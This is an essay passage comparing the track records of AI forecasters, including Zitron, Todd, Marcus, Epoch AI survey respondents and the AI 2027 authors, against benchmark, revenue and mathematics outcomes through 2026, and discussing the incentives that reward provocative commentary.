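Luu calls Zitron "a kind of anti-Yegge", meaning that his predictions are even worse than his score suggests. Yegge's were better than his score, because many that failed as written were right about the direction of change. In an earlier review of Yegge's 2004 predictions, Luu discussed the forecast that Apple would sell more laptops than the established makers combined. Apple led the market by 2010 if tablets are counted, but Luu doubted that it had outsold all the others together. Yegge also predicted that whoever built a single place for people to socialize, create things and compete with each other would become very rich, and Facebook started in 2004. Luu attributed most of Yegge's misses to people taking longer to give up an old technology than an enthusiast expects.

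Anyone who planned around Yegge's predictions would mostly have been a few years early. Zitron's predictions would have led them to expect too few Gemini users, too little revenue at OpenAI, too low a price for Cursor and no improvement in models. Zitron was wrong about the direction in all of these cases, so partial credit for direction wouldn't raise his score. The comparison can't show who is right about a crash, because the outcome isn't known yet.

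### Benjamin Todd's review of AI forecasts

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of falling for company hype. In October 2026 he checked his own forecasts and other people's against the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He looked at forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Many of the numbers come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

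| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (difficult programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
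| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, and by his account only slightly. Anyone who heard a leader say "in six months" and took it to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

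The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve problems like the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was 2054. AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

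Todd gives two main reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If a score doubles at a steady pace, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%. Someone who expects another two-point rise from 10% will predict 12% instead. The doubling has to stop as scores approach 100%, but by then a forecaster who counted in points will already have predicted scores that were far too low.

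Todd graded himself, and the result suits him because readers had accused him of believing the hype. But he also reports where slower expectations were right. He and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

His rule for company leaders is also generous. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025, about 20 months later. If "six months" can mean up to 18 months, then 20 months can mean up to 60, and nobody could mark Musk wrong until April 2029.

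An earlier set of forecasts supports Todd's finding about superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from a tournament on existential risk. It reports that language models scored much higher on three tests than forecasters had expected, and that superforecasters were further off than experts. Across all 38 questions, though, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well and that both clearly beat educated members of the public. Superforecasters also didn't all agree about AI. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of them expected models to solve at least 60% of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030.

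### Forecasters who expected fast progress

"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people about the year ahead. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents' median forecasts for test scores were fairly close to the actual results.

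| Test | Score when they answered | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These four forecasts missed by an average of about 10 percentage points. A forecast of no change would have missed by about 40, or by about 30 after allowing for o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024 that raised two of the starting scores. Zitron never made forecasts for these tests and thinks companies game them. But "no change" fairly represents what he was saying that month, and it missed by three to four times as much as the forecasts of people he would probably call boosters.

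The same people did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined yearly rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI thinks many of them assumed revenue would double or triple, when it grew almost fivefold. This is the best excuse for Zitron's doubts about OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years guessed only about half the true revenue, so it wasn't foolish for an outsider to find the companies' targets hard to believe, though Zitron was still much too sure that they were absurd.

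### Gary Marcus's 16 out of 17

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a better-known academic critic of language models who began making predictions about them before ChatGPT. At the end of 2025, he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for the year (94%) as correct, which is about what a calibrated forecaster should get on such predictions.

The list that Marcus published in *Review of past predictions* around New Year 2025 explains much of the score. In at least nine of the predictions, he said that something already happening would continue, such as light US regulation and copyright lawsuits. Three of the nine were that unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors would each continue to "haunt" generative AI, which is close to counting one prediction three times. Luu's rules from 2022 would have excluded most of the nine. Several others were also very safe, such as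 the prediction that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year.

Some of the safe predictions were worth making because prominent people had said the opposite. Marcus was replying to Musk when he wrote that there would be no AGI in 2025. He also had a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI could complete a set of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027, and he predicted that no single system would complete more than four of them by the end of 2025. The researcher Jessica Taylor independently marked this prediction correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, judging that AI could perhaps do one of the tasks.

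Otherwise Marcus graded himself, as Kurzweil did when he awarded himself 86%. Marcus also considered his 2024 predictions almost entirely correct. One was that GPT-5 wouldn't come out that year. It didn't, but o1 and the first reasoning models did, so a grader who cares more about whether AI made a major advance than about the model's name may not mark that prediction right. An outside project by davegoldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT grade 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter and found him right more often than wrong, especially on specific technical points. Those claims include criticism of existing models as well as forecasts, so the result isn't a score for predictions.

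The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, is a more useful baseline because it tries to make predictions that could fail. It has publicly graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partly right and 23 misses. That is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. It grades itself too, but people who follow AI closely and take some risk with their predictions seem to be right about half the time, well below Marcus's 94%.

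Unlike Zitron, though, Marcus sorted his predictions by confidence, gave most of them a deadline and admitted he had been "flat out wrong about investors" after being unsure whether OpenAI could raise another big round. He also wrote that AI would presumably overcome its weaknesses someday, though current techniques hadn't. Zitron could have complained just as loudly about hallucinations in 2024 and still kept a good record if he had predicted only that they would last another year.

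Marcus did worse when he went beyond such predictions. Todd reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee AI's advance in mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus also wrote that people would remember 2025 as the year the bubble peaked. He acknowledged that valuations might rise first, so this prediction is about as hard to resolve as Zitron's undated ones.

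### "AI's promoters were wrong too"

Luu replies that other people's errors don't make Zitron any less wrong. This settles whether Zitron's predictions failed, but it doesn't help a reader decide whom to believe next time. For that, the reader needs to know the size and direction of everyone's errors.

The promoters made mistakes. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 in her collection overestimated AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and Taylor marked this false. Someone else predicted that a new AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months.

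This seems to contradict Todd because the two looked at different people. Taylor collected predictions that people chose to make in public, and she points out that people who expect a dramatic year are more likely to announce it. Todd relied mostly on panels and surveys, in which everyone answers the same questions, including people who would never have posted a forecast. So the public debate can be full of hype while most people with an opinion expect too little.

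The errors also differ in size. One forecaster on Taylor's list gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. He was wrong, but AI seems to have solved one about nine months after his deadline. If so, the researchers' median date was about 28 years too late. *AI 2027*, which Zitron mocked, was also too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. A reader who believed the scenario would have expected too much progress, but would have been closer to the truth than one who believed Zitron and expected none.

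Zitron's defenders have better evidence on how useful AI is in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on test scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work. He measured the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. The estimates from test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100 for both. This supports Zitron's complaint that benchmarks overstate what models can do, and it is a serious problem for Todd's review, which relies heavily on benchmarks. But the real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle still grew longer between June and October 2026, so the data don't support Zitron's claim that models aren't improving.

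Forecasters can also be compared by what they do after a miss. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the survey of 421 people, predicted that by the end of the year models would complete 24-hour software tasks about half the time. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She wrote this with ten months of the year left, even though the measurement was so uncertain that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

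Marcus (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk's 2024 forecast of AI smarter than any person by 2025 failed, and that in August 2026 he predicted superhuman AI for all digital work by the end of 2027. Marcus twice offered to bet him a million dollars and got no reply. The defense of Zitron is fair on this point, because Musk moves his dates much as Zitron does and faces little more scrutiny for it.

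### Firm positions and large audiences

Michał Zalewski, a security researcher whom Luu quotes, thinks people hold on to such positions because of how commentary is rewarded. Nobody gets many podcast invitations by saying that AI has some merit and some hype. A provocative claim attracts attention, the attention encourages a stronger claim, and eventually the opinion is "an identity, a personal brand" that its owner can't easily change. Zalewski gives Zitron as an example. He made a similar complaint about his own field in *Why I refrain from infosec punditry*, written under the name lcamtuf, saying that commentators are usually rewarded for being provocative and that nobody holds them accountable when they are wrong.

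The argument applies equally to AI promoters. Musk's August prediction had 1.5 million views on X when Marcus wrote about it. The argument also isn't evidence that Zitron is insincere, because someone who believed every word would get the same rewards.

Luu agrees about the incentives but doubts that a writer has to follow them. His counterexample is Simon Willison, whose style he describes as the opposite of clickbait. Luu suspects that Willison has had the most widely read blog among programmers for the past three or four years, and guesses that more programmers and other serious users of AI read him than read Zitron. Sponsorships seem to let Willison work full time on open-source software. Luu also tries to avoid clickbait, and his own site recorded 610,000 unique visitors in a month, though he can't tell how many were bots.

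These are mostly guesses, but subscriber numbers give them some support. Around New Year 2025, when Marcus was sorting his predictions by confidence, he had 50,000 subscribers, almost the same as Zitron. Marcus is a bold writer, so this shows only that he didn't obviously lose readers by stating how sure he was.

Luu concedes that Willison could never win a mass audience like Zitron's. Luu looked at the comments under the video interview in which Zitron denied that models had improved. In the top comments, viewers all supported Zitron and treated the interviewer's corrections as bias or ignorance.
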